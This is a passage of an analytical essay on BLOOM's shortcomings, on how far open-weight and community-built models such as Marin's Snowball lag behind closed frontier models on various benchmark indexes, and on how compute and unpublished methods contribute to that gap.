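| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

A shortage of training text can explain why BLOOM performed poorly for the compute it used, but not why it did worse than MT-NLG, which used about twice as much compute and came second for accuracy in Liang and colleagues' ranking. The shortage also doesn't count against collective work in particular, since DeepMind had made the same mistake with Gopher. DeepMind could then train Chinchilla, but BigScience had one grant for one large run, and it learned of the mistake when that run was already under way.

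The best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ from 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, mentions evidence that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often deliberately go far above 20, because a small model trained for longer takes little compute to run. Neither point suggests that a ratio of 2 is a good choice.

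Post-training accounts for part of the gap between BLOOM and the leading models. Apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, Liang and colleagues tested only two models trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and one from Anthropic. Both finished in the top three for accuracy, although Anthropic's had less than a third of BLOOM's parameters. BigScience also made a post-trained version, BLOOMZ, by training BLOOM further on 83 datasets rewritten as requests. BLOOMZ was much better than BLOOM at unfamiliar tasks when given no examples, but its first-attempt score on the coding problems fell from 15.5% to 12.1%.

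Training on many languages probably weakened BLOOM's performance in English too. Before the main run, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues in BigScience's design group tested this in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). They trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of web text, one in English only and one in 13 languages. On a set of English tasks where guessing would score 33.3%, the English-only model averaged 41.7% and the multilingual model 38.6%. The multilingual model's margin over guessing was therefore more than a third smaller.

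I would not assume the same loss in a model more than a hundred times larger, which has more capacity for several languages at once.

BLOOM matched the original GPT-3 in English although only about 110 billion of its training tokens were English, assuming tokens were divided among languages in the same proportions as bytes. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them English. More English text would still very likely have raised BLOOM's English scores, but BigScience accepted the lower scores because the project's purpose was to build a multilingual model.

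Speakers of languages outside the 46 gained much less. *Understanding BLOOM* (2022) tested small versions of the model on German, which is not in ROOTS, and found that they did only slightly better than guessing on a reasoning task, even after further training on the same task in English. The full model could translate from Galician, which is also not in ROOTS, but Galician is very close to Portuguese, which is.

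Clark suspected another cause, that choosing data by committee had produced a corpus that was admirable but not especially good for performance. The evidence for this is thinner. When the design group compared sources of English text, models trained on the Pile and on another filtered web collection each averaged 42.8%, against 41.7% for OSCAR. OSCAR was the part of ROOTS that the volunteers had not picked by hand, and the final corpus used a newer, better version. The comparison didn't include ROOTS itself, so it can't show whether the hand-picked sources helped or hurt.

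Clark's suspicion still has some merit. Developers usually define good data as whatever raises test scores, and BigScience deliberately rejected that definition. Its only criterion for filtering was whether people had written a text for other people to read. A team that doesn't select data for performance will probably get a weaker model. The careful process also limited how much text the volunteers could gather. Given the shortage of tokens, that limit may have mattered more than their choice of sources.

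Having only one attempt also made the engineers cautious. After a trial run with 104 billion parameters became unstable, they added an extra step near the model's input to steady the training. In small experiments, this step lowered the average score from 43.5% to 42.2%. The team later suspected that the instability came from the trial run's number format, which it had since replaced, so the extra step may have lowered BLOOM's performance unnecessarily.

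### What became of BLOOM

Clark called BLOOM both a "template" for large collaborations and a "cautionary tale" about performance. Clark thought building it this way was a milestone, but that a community project of that size ought to produce something impressive and useful. Clark proposed to revise this verdict if people put BLOOM into production or made it a useful research artefact.

Researchers did use BLOOM. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) tracked how three BLOOM models came to use the same internal parts for different languages, and whether this coincided with transferring skills between languages. The study relied on copies of the models that BigScience had saved at several points during training. Customers of a closed model can't do this kind of work because the company provides only the finished model. However, the three models had between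 0.56 and 1.7 billion parameters, and *Understanding BLOOM* also used small versions. The 176-billion-parameter model, which took most of the effort, was hardly necessary for studies like these.

Production use is harder to trace, since people can run downloaded weights without telling anyone, but the available evidence suggests there was little of it. Linåker and colleagues found no community-driven projects among the 250 widely downloaded models they selected in 2025. BLOOM's scores also gave businesses little reason to pay to run it. OpenCodePapers' *multi task language understanding on mmlu*, a collection of published results, lists BLOOM at 39.1% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, at 39.2%. Chinchilla scored 67.5% with about one and a half times BLOOM's training compute. Different teams ran these tests, so small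 differences aren't meaningful, but the gap to Chinchilla is large. BLOOM passed the research half of Clark's test but, as far as the evidence shows, failed the half about production use.

BigScience's defenders can answer that the project's value was political, so this is the wrong test. Akiki and colleagues describe it as a counterweight to a field that trains models first and asks questions later. Besides the model and the corpus, the project produced at least 16 papers, a licence that restricts harmful uses and a review of the relevant law by 30 legal scholars. It also showed governments that a mostly unpaid group using a public computer could build a model of GPT-3's class. Liang and colleagues, who were not judging their own project, credited BLOOM, OPT and a Chinese university's model with greatly narrowing the gap between open and closed models over the previous year. They thought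 that gap mattered for who holds power over the technology.

This reply is convincing about skills and scrutiny, which don't require a leading model. Hundreds of people gained experience of work that few outside large companies had done, and anyone can read their records of what went wrong. The reply is much less convincing about the power to bargain with a company or do without it. For English tasks, people who wanted a free model could do better with OPT if its licence allowed their use, and those who needed the best model had to pay for a closed one. BLOOM was more useful in some other languages, where its rivals were weaker.

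This kind of political value also fades unless someone keeps up the work. BigScience wound down its organised activity in May 2022, before it released BLOOM. Its follow-up projects were narrower, with BigCode working on programming and BigLAM on material from libraries, archives and museums. Other organisations later built more publicly funded models, but BigScience had no permanent staff or budget, and no guaranteed access to a supercomputer, to build a second large model that corrected its mistakes.

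## How far behind the leading models are open and community-built ones?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one on a broad index of tests. Estimates by other methods range from four to ten months. Community-built models are further behind, probably by close to two years. Companies such as Moonshot and Amazon build the strongest open-weight models, so a smaller gap between open-weight and closed models would not necessarily mean that volunteers and universities were catching up.

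### How to measure a lag

An open model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached its score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this lag for several models as of 3 December, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, led the index with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

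An open model's lag behind the frontier depends on the day one measures it. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Raschka's figures, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 95 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, are for release days, so they show those models at their closest to the frontier.

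The frontier also rises in steps, because companies release models every few weeks or months. Ergo scored only 14 points less than Kimi, but its lag was 84 days longer. If Ergo had scored slightly more than Claude Fable 5, Raschka would have measured its lag from a later closed model, so a point or two could have shortened the lag by weeks.

All this requires a scale that works for models from different years. A single benchmark won't do, since models eventually answer nearly everything on it correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar way to put models and benchmarks on one scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In its standard form, item response theory assumes that

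expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can then have comparable scores, as long as other models took both tests.

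The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. Epoch AI notes that a 5-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that when the index began, such a gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

### Do eight points equal four months?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind closed ones since January. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, it had found a gap of about three months, or 7 points. This is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the earlier average was 3.5 months before rounding, and four months is well within its 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also changed its method, from averaging the lag over levels of capability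 to averaging it over days.

The two halves of the 2026 estimate don't seem to match. Since September 2024 the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points should take almost seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

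Six months and 6.9 months are compatible, given the uncertainty. The 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, and at 14 points a year, a 7-point gap equals six months. Raschka compares scores directly, without allowing for noise, so six months is the fairer figure to compare with Raschka's.

The 2025 estimate fails the same check by a wider margin. Models that don't reason at length before answering, which made up the frontier for most of that period, improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 7 points would take 14 months, and even at the later, faster rate it would take six. Epoch AI's lag may be so much shorter because it allowed for small differences in score. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126. When the frontier is rising by 6 points a year, a one-point allowance can shorten the measured lag by a couple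 of months.

Mozilla reached a similar lag from different data. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete such tasks half the time. Mozilla's fit to METR's results gives closed models a time horizon 1.74 times as long as that of open ones, and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. The lag follows from those two numbers:

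lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio) = 5.5 × 0.80 = 4.4 months

Mozilla also estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and small errors in either rate would change that date considerably.

### Why private tests give a longer lag

In a spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, the best open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the leading models on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers could not see, and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

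The analysts set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Raschka's index gives R1 the same lag, 130 days. The comparison leaves out thresholds that no open model has crossed yet, so it covers only leads that closed models have since lost, and they may keep their present leads for longer.

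The most likely reason for the difference is that public tests overstate open models' abilities. Questions and answers from a public benchmark can end up in training data, and developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Both can raise a model's score without making it equally better at other work. Developers of closed models can do this too, but Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do it more, and warns that its own four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

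Some of the difference may come from problems with the private tests. Their owners often run open models through outside hosts to keep the questions from the developers, and a host that sets up a model badly can lower its score. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and questions from another may have leaked to closed companies whose models it tested. Poor hosting and access to the questions would both make the gap look larger than it is. But the lag grew on both private and public tests after January 2025, when R1 brought open models closest to the frontier, and these problems don't easily explain the growth on public tests.

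The private results are probably the better guide to whether an open model can replace a closed one at unfamiliar work. The lag in ordinary use, which nobody has measured directly, could be longer still, because closed companies have more paying customers and so learn more about where their models fail.

### Why the choice of benchmark matters

A single model can clearly lead on some tests and clearly trail on others. The table compares Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, with closed models from the same summer. Mozilla collected the results in the first four rows, mostly from tests the vendors ran, and the last row comes from Epoch AI.

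| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend Code Arena | Website code, by blind votes | First overall at its debut | Behind Kimi K3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 88.3 | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FrontierSWE | Real software repairs | 81.2 | 86.6 (Claude Fable 5) |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work, graded by experts | 92 Elo points lower | Claude Fable 5 |
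| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 157.3 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |

Under the usual Elo formula, a 92-point lead means graders would prefer Fable 5's work to Kimi K3's about 63% of the time, which is a real but not overwhelming advantage.

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag vary too. Raschka puts it at 95 days when Moonshot published the weights. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released 133 days before Kimi K3 came out. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis scored Kimi K3 above Fable 5 on their own set of tests, which would mean no lag. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it and partly because they don't think benchmarks capture real work well.

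Cloutier and colleagues object to drawing one trend through several years of results, because they think each era brings a new kind of model that makes the old benchmarks irrelevant. They describe three eras, in which developers first made models larger, then taught them to reason at length, and now build agents that carry out long tasks with tools. At the start of each era, a closed company takes the lead, and its competitors work out how it did so.

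By this measure, open models are catching up faster. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the current era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues say the time halves with each era. That roughly fits the Opus 4.5 figure, but the GPT-5.2 figure is only 30% lower than the one for o1-preview.

More importantly, the results measure how long open models take to match the first model of an era, while closed companies keep releasing better ones. When an updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI had already released its stronger o3. The results are good evidence that new techniques spread faster than they used to, but not that open models are equally close to the newest closed ones.

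Some abilities reach open models more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at 6 to 7 months, at the upper end of the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate. In September, Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models are also weaker on long documents. Mozilla reports that when testers hid several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%.

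The gap also depends on the user's hardware, because the open models that lead these rankings are too big for most people to run themselves. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (a different index from the one Raschka used), and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

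### Models that companies keep to themselves

Every lag so far is measured from the day a closed model became available to the public, but the company had a working model before then. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also consider the possibility that Mythos, Anthropic's counterpart to Fable 5, finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Fable 5 came out.

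If so, Anthropic had a model roughly as capable as Fable 5 about 291 days before Amazon Ergo was at that level on 3 December, which increases Ergo's lag from six months to nearly ten. This overstates Amazon's delay, because Amazon must also have finished training Ergo some time before releasing it. A fair comparison would use the dates when each company finished training, but companies seldom publish these.

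Companies may also never release some models. Epoch AI gives safety, commercial advantage and competition as possible reasons. Its index can include only models with enough public test results, so the lag it measures is a lower limit on how far open models are behind the best that exist.

A customer choosing between products can ignore unreleased models when judging how far open models lag. But those models matter most to anyone worried that a small group might use far better AI to seize power or to speed up its own research.

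### Two forecasts

In June 2023, an audience member at Tel Aviv University asked OpenAI's leaders whether open models could match GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, replied that one might someday, but that companies would have a much more powerful model by then, so there would always be a gap, and it might grow. *Can Artificial Intelligence be Open Sourced?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports the exchange.

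Open developers matched GPT-4, but by then closed companies had mostly moved ahead. In the summer of 2024, though, Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Whether the gap has grown depends on the measure. It has grown since early 2025 on the 17 benchmarks, while Cloutier and colleagues find that open models catch up faster.

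Three years later, in June 2026, a founder of the company Doubleword published a forecast in the opposite direction. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) plotted how far open models lagged behind the leading ones on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026.

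The title was partly a joke. Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed almost constant, at just under five months. Much of the progress was in coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. The lag grew moderately on most of the other measures.

On 3 December, the best open model was 93 days and 31 points behind the frontier on the Progress Index. This is only a rough test of Dborin's trend line, which was based on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests in that index, so old and new scores are hard to compare. Raschka (2026) warns that a changed score may reflect the new tests as much as the model. Even so, an open model that had caught up with the frontier should not be 31 points behind on a similar index from the same company.

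The flat average of 93 days was the better estimate, though it was also well short of five months. A straight line fitted to a shrinking lag eventually reaches zero, whatever causes the lag to shrink. Here the lag shrank largely because of coding, where it had little further to fall.

### How far behind are community-built models?

Marin, the open lab that began at Stanford, has published the most direct estimate of this gap. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Marin's Snowball model 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Snowball, released in October 2026, has 67 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active for each token.

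Feuer, who works on Marin, compared Snowball with a group of such models by ranking them on each benchmark and averaging the ranks, so a lower average is better. Snowball averaged 8.13, and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, averaged 8.93. Under the statistical test Feuer used, a difference of 4.14 or less could be due to chance, so the comparison does not show that either model is better. It also could not distinguish Snowball from a model that averaged 4.5, so it gives only a rough idea of where Snowball stands.

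OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, almost 15 months before Feuer's post, and that gap fits the upper end of the range. Marin ran the tests itself, but under a published policy that lets outsiders check its claims.

Results for an earlier Marin model are similar. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the base version of Marin 32B beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tasks and had an average rank close to that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. When the post appeared in December 2025, Gemma 3 was about nine months old and Qwen 2.5 about fifteen. Marin 32B was level with Ai2's Olmo 3 32B on the same tests. However, these were base models, and most people use post-trained models.

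Other community projects have been further behind. BLOOM was roughly level with a two-year-old closed model when BigScience released it. INTELLECT-1, which contributors trained together over the internet in 2024, scored 100.2 on Epoch AI's index. Meta's LLaMA-33B, released in February 2023, scored 106.9, so INTELLECT-1 was at least 21 months behind the best open-weight models. The lag was shorter against models of about the same size as INTELLECT-1, which has only 10 billion parameters. Llama 2-13B, which scored 105.6, was 16 months old when INTELLECT-1 was released. Both estimates are very uncertain because INTELLECT-1's true score could plausibly be anywhere between 90 and 106.

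Such comparisons are scarce because independent testers concentrate on models that many people use. Epoch AI's October 2025 data, for instance, include Ai2's OLMo 2 13B without a score on the index. If nobody else tests a community project's model, the project has to do it, and readers must trust its choice of benchmarks and competitors.

Snowball may also be a poor guide to what Marin can do now. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the project's much larger model, with 535 billion parameters, finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. A fair comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro is not possible until that model has been through post-training.

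### Why the two lags do not add up

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models, and Snowball was 9 to 15 months behind similar open-weight models. Adding these figures would put Snowball 12 to 18 months behind the best closed models, but the actual gap is probably longer.

The main problem with adding Raschka's and Feuer's estimates is that they cover models of different sizes. Raschka compared the best open-weight models of any size, including Amazon Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Feuer compared Snowball only with models in its own size class. The sum therefore leaves out the gap between the best small open models and the best large ones.

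A rough way around this is to find when a closed model first reached Snowball's level. In Feuer's tests, Snowball was level with gpt-oss, which comes in two sizes. On Epoch AI's index, the smaller scored 136.8 and the larger 140.7. The first closed model to outscore both was OpenAI's o1, with 142.7, on 17 December 2024. Snowball came out more than 22 months later.

The same method gives longer lags when it includes open-weight models of any size than the 9 to 15 months that Feuer found within Snowball's own size class. DeepSeek's R1 was the first to outscore the smaller gpt-oss, 21 months before Snowball, and the updated R1 was the first to outscore the larger one, 17 months before Snowball.

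These figures depend on the match between Snowball and gpt-oss, which is loose and rests on Marin's choice of tests. Epoch AI's score for the smaller gpt-oss is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 127.5 to 139.4. But the error would have to be large to bring the lag behind closed models down to 12 months, because the best score on the index was already about 150 in October 2025, 12 months before Snowball's release.

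Part of Snowball's 22-month lag comes from the decision to build a small model, which no amount of skill would have made equal to one many times its size. But companies' small models have lagged less. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, size accounts for about half of Snowball's lag.

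## Why are community projects behind, and can donated or public computers help?

Snowball's small size explains perhaps half of its lag behind the best closed models. A shortage of computers is the obvious possible explanation for the other half, and for the decision to build a small model. Donors and governments have begun to relieve that shortage. Marin is a good test of whether this helps, because it has trained models with one full-time engineer on borrowed chips and with ten on a large donation of chips, and it keeps public records of both periods.

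### From one engineer to ten

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024, hoping to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model. A Google programme for researchers gave them access to 512 cores of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin 8B equalled or beat the Llama model on 16 of 19 tests. The team started training before it fully knew the best recipe, and changed the recipe along the way. Marin's retrospective on the 8B model calls this the "Tootsie Roll" process.

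The same approach went less smoothly for Marin 32B, a model four times as large. Training began on spare TPUs that Google could take back at any time. The team started with four groups of chips and dropped to three when capacity ran short, so it had to change how much text went into each batch to divide it evenly among the three groups. It then moved to an older machine that it could reserve.

After about 70,000 training steps, Marin 32B's loss (its error in predicting text) kept jumping upwards. The engineers limited the size of each adjustment to the weights, skipped suspicious updates and tried a different training algorithm, but the spikes came back. At 80,000 steps they changed the network itself by adding QK-norm, which rescales the numbers the model compares to determine which earlier words matter, so that no comparison can produce too large a value. The spikes disappeared, and the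 loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens. According to Marin's retrospective on the 32B model, the team had considered QK-norm at the start but left it out because its 8B model had been stable without it.

Two mistakes with data then spoiled the last stage of training. The team used a poor method of shuffling the text, and an old file left on the cluster contained questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The leak lowered the model's score because the leaked questions were in a different format from the test. The team repeated the last stage with better shuffling and cleaner data, which raised the GSM8K score from 54.7% to 69.1% and the score on the HumanEval coding problems from 29.3% to 42.7%. The repeat used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the 6.4 trillion that went into the finished model.

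Hall concluded that one full-time person was not enough to look after a large run on improvised equipment. Around that time, Jeff Hammerbacher offered to bring Marin into Open Athena, a non-profit he and three others had founded in 2024 to give academics access to frontier AI. Marin's full-time staff grew from one to ten, all now employed by Open Athena. In 2026 the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation gave the project a year's computing. Jensen Huang is Nvidia's chief executive, and the gift included 768 of the company's GB200 chips, which the cloud company CoreWeave hosts.

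### The 535-billion-parameter run

Marin used those chips to train a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, pretraining took

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) gives Marin's own compute figure as 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, for a planned 18.75 trillion tokens. Either way, the run is a smaller step up from Marin 32B than the parameter count suggests, because Marin 32B activates all its parameters for every token and so took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about half as much.

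Before training began, the team published a forecast of how well the finished model would predict text. The method comes from Delphi, an earlier set of Marin models. Researchers train several small models with one recipe and fit a curve to their losses, commonly of the form

loss = E + k / C^γ

where C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and γ are constants. They then read off the loss for the large run. According to Hall, Delphi's curves predicted the loss of models trained with 300 times as much compute to within 0.2%.

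Some invented numbers show why that is hard. Suppose E is 1.87 and the small models' loss is 0.90 higher. If γ, estimated from a handful of small runs, is 0.15, using 300 times the compute divides that 0.90 by 300^0.15, or 2.35, and the forecast loss is about 2.25. If γ is really 0.14, the large model will finish at about 2.275, so an error of 0.01 in the exponent is enough to make the forecast miss by 1%.

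A miss of 1% also matters more than it sounds. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-AI company Magic, reports that using about ten times as much compute cut the loss of Magic's model by 4% on private code and 6% on research papers. At those rates, lowering loss by 1% takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as much compute.

For the 535B run, Marin trained four small models, the largest with 27.7 billion parameters, for about 1% of the final run's cost. In these models, the team noticed an instability that grew worse the longer a model trained, and added a penalty to control it before committing the donated compute to a single run.

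Marin's record so far is good. Dial reports that its two previous mixture-of-experts models finished within 1% of their targets, with no loss spikes. One of them, with 129 billion parameters, achieved a lower loss than the 2.252 the team had publicly forecast (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). In early September, about two weeks into the 535B run, Hall wrote that it was matching its forecast "almost boringly well". The run finished on 5 November, almost four weeks before the finish date given in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

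The 535B forecast was a lower bound, because the team intended to improve the recipe during training, and it did change the data mix partway through. Beating the forecast would therefore show that the run had gone well, but it would be weaker evidence for the forecasting method than if the recipe had stayed the same.

The forecasts do show that a ten-person open project can now use a large donation without wasting it, which was far from obvious after Marin 32B. Dial distinguishes between approaching the frontier, where a slightly weaker model is still worth nearly as much, and becoming users' first choice, where a model is worth little unless it is the best. Marin chose the first goal, which is sensible for research but limits how much pressure the model can put on a company's prices.

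### How much of the gap is compute?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is about 40 times the compute of Marin's largest run. Marin would need almost nine years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speed it achieved on its 768 chips.

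The actual ratio could be well below 40. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that the total includes post-training. Marin's figure covers only pretraining. But a reply to the post points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, having used more.

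The comparison depends heavily on how companies divide their compute between pretraining and post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI together, in which pretraining fell from 67% of their compute to 7% between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, split in the same 7-to-55 proportion, its pretraining would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁵, only four or five times as much as Marin's. This calculation is loose because the estimate covers everything the companies run, including experiments, but it suggests that Marin is much closer to Anthropic in pretraining than the ratio of 40 implies, and much further behind in post-training.

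Companies that release their weights are a closer comparison. Magic says it matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, using around half of what GPT-3 took. GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, so Magic's claim implies roughly 8 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro. The table compares that estimate with the figures for Marin's models and for Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium trained.

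| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | – | about 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Most 2026 Claude models | – | – | under 10²⁶, with post-training |

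A model's quality depends on more than compute. Apertus used more than twice as much compute as Marin's largest run and nearly as much as V4 Pro, yet it was never among the leading open-weight models. Marin, meanwhile, learned to get more out of each operation. Its Snowball model used a tenth as much compute as Marin 32B, but Feuer reports that Snowball's base model beat Marin 32B on the same tests Marin had used to launch the older model.

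Compute still explains part of Snowball's lag. Feuer also ranked Snowball against similar models after adjusting for the compute each had used. Snowball came first, though its lead over the second model could be due to chance. Without the adjustment, it was only level with gpt-oss. Feuer calls the science behind the adjustment immature, so the result is only weak evidence that Marin uses its compute fairly well.

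A foundation or a government can now afford a final training run. Magic estimates that a run ten times the size of the one it used to match V4 Pro, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, would cost about $4 million. At the same price per operation, Marin's 535B run would have cost about $6 million. The rest of a project, including failed experiments, post-training and salaries, costs more than the final run.

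Teams also get less work out of donated chips they aren't used to. Marin had built its software for Google's TPUs and had to move all of it to Nvidia's chips in a few weeks. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips and constantly sends tokens between them. The team found no existing software that did this fast enough within its system, so it wrote its own. Over roughly 80 days, 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations on 768 chips works out to about 470 trillion a second per chip. Nvidia rates this kind of chip at about 2,500 trillion in the number format commonly used for training, so Marin got roughly a fifth of the advertised speed. Epoch AI puts the top of the typical range at half. At that speed, the same donation would have allowed more than twice as much training.

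### What companies do not publish

Better methods can make up for having fewer computers, but the companies keep many of their best methods secret. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Even the results of that work were largely secret until late 2026. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and noted that the decision had taken some thought because the record shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Marin publishes its losses while a model is still training.

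OpenAI has recorded the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same hidden sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast. Loss is a logarithm, so a drop of 0.022 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 2% (e^0.022 = 1.022), and a drop of 0.156 means that it rises by about 17%.

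Scaling laws predict that loss falls more slowly as it gets lower, so something besides steady growth in compute probably changed. One possibility is that AI has begun to speed up the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, along with a backlog of unused computers. This fits the timing, since OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

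If OpenAI was catching up with its own backlog, the fast decline should end, and outsiders such as community projects could rediscover the same improvements. If AI is doing the research, whoever has the best model will keep finding improvements sooner. Either way, outsiders can see that OpenAI's models improved, but not how.

Magic's results suggest how much secret methods could be worth. The company says its recipe needs a small fraction of the compute of leading open-weight base models, thanks to tens of changes to the network, the training algorithm and the data. The claimed saving varies widely with the test text and the comparison model. Against V4 Pro, it is 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems but 21-fold on mathematics papers. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it is 15-fold on worked solutions. Magic designed the tests and reported the figures itself, and the tests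 measure how well a model predicts text, not how useful it is. But even a 15-fold saving, if it holds up, would help Marin more than another gift of the same size from the Huang foundation.

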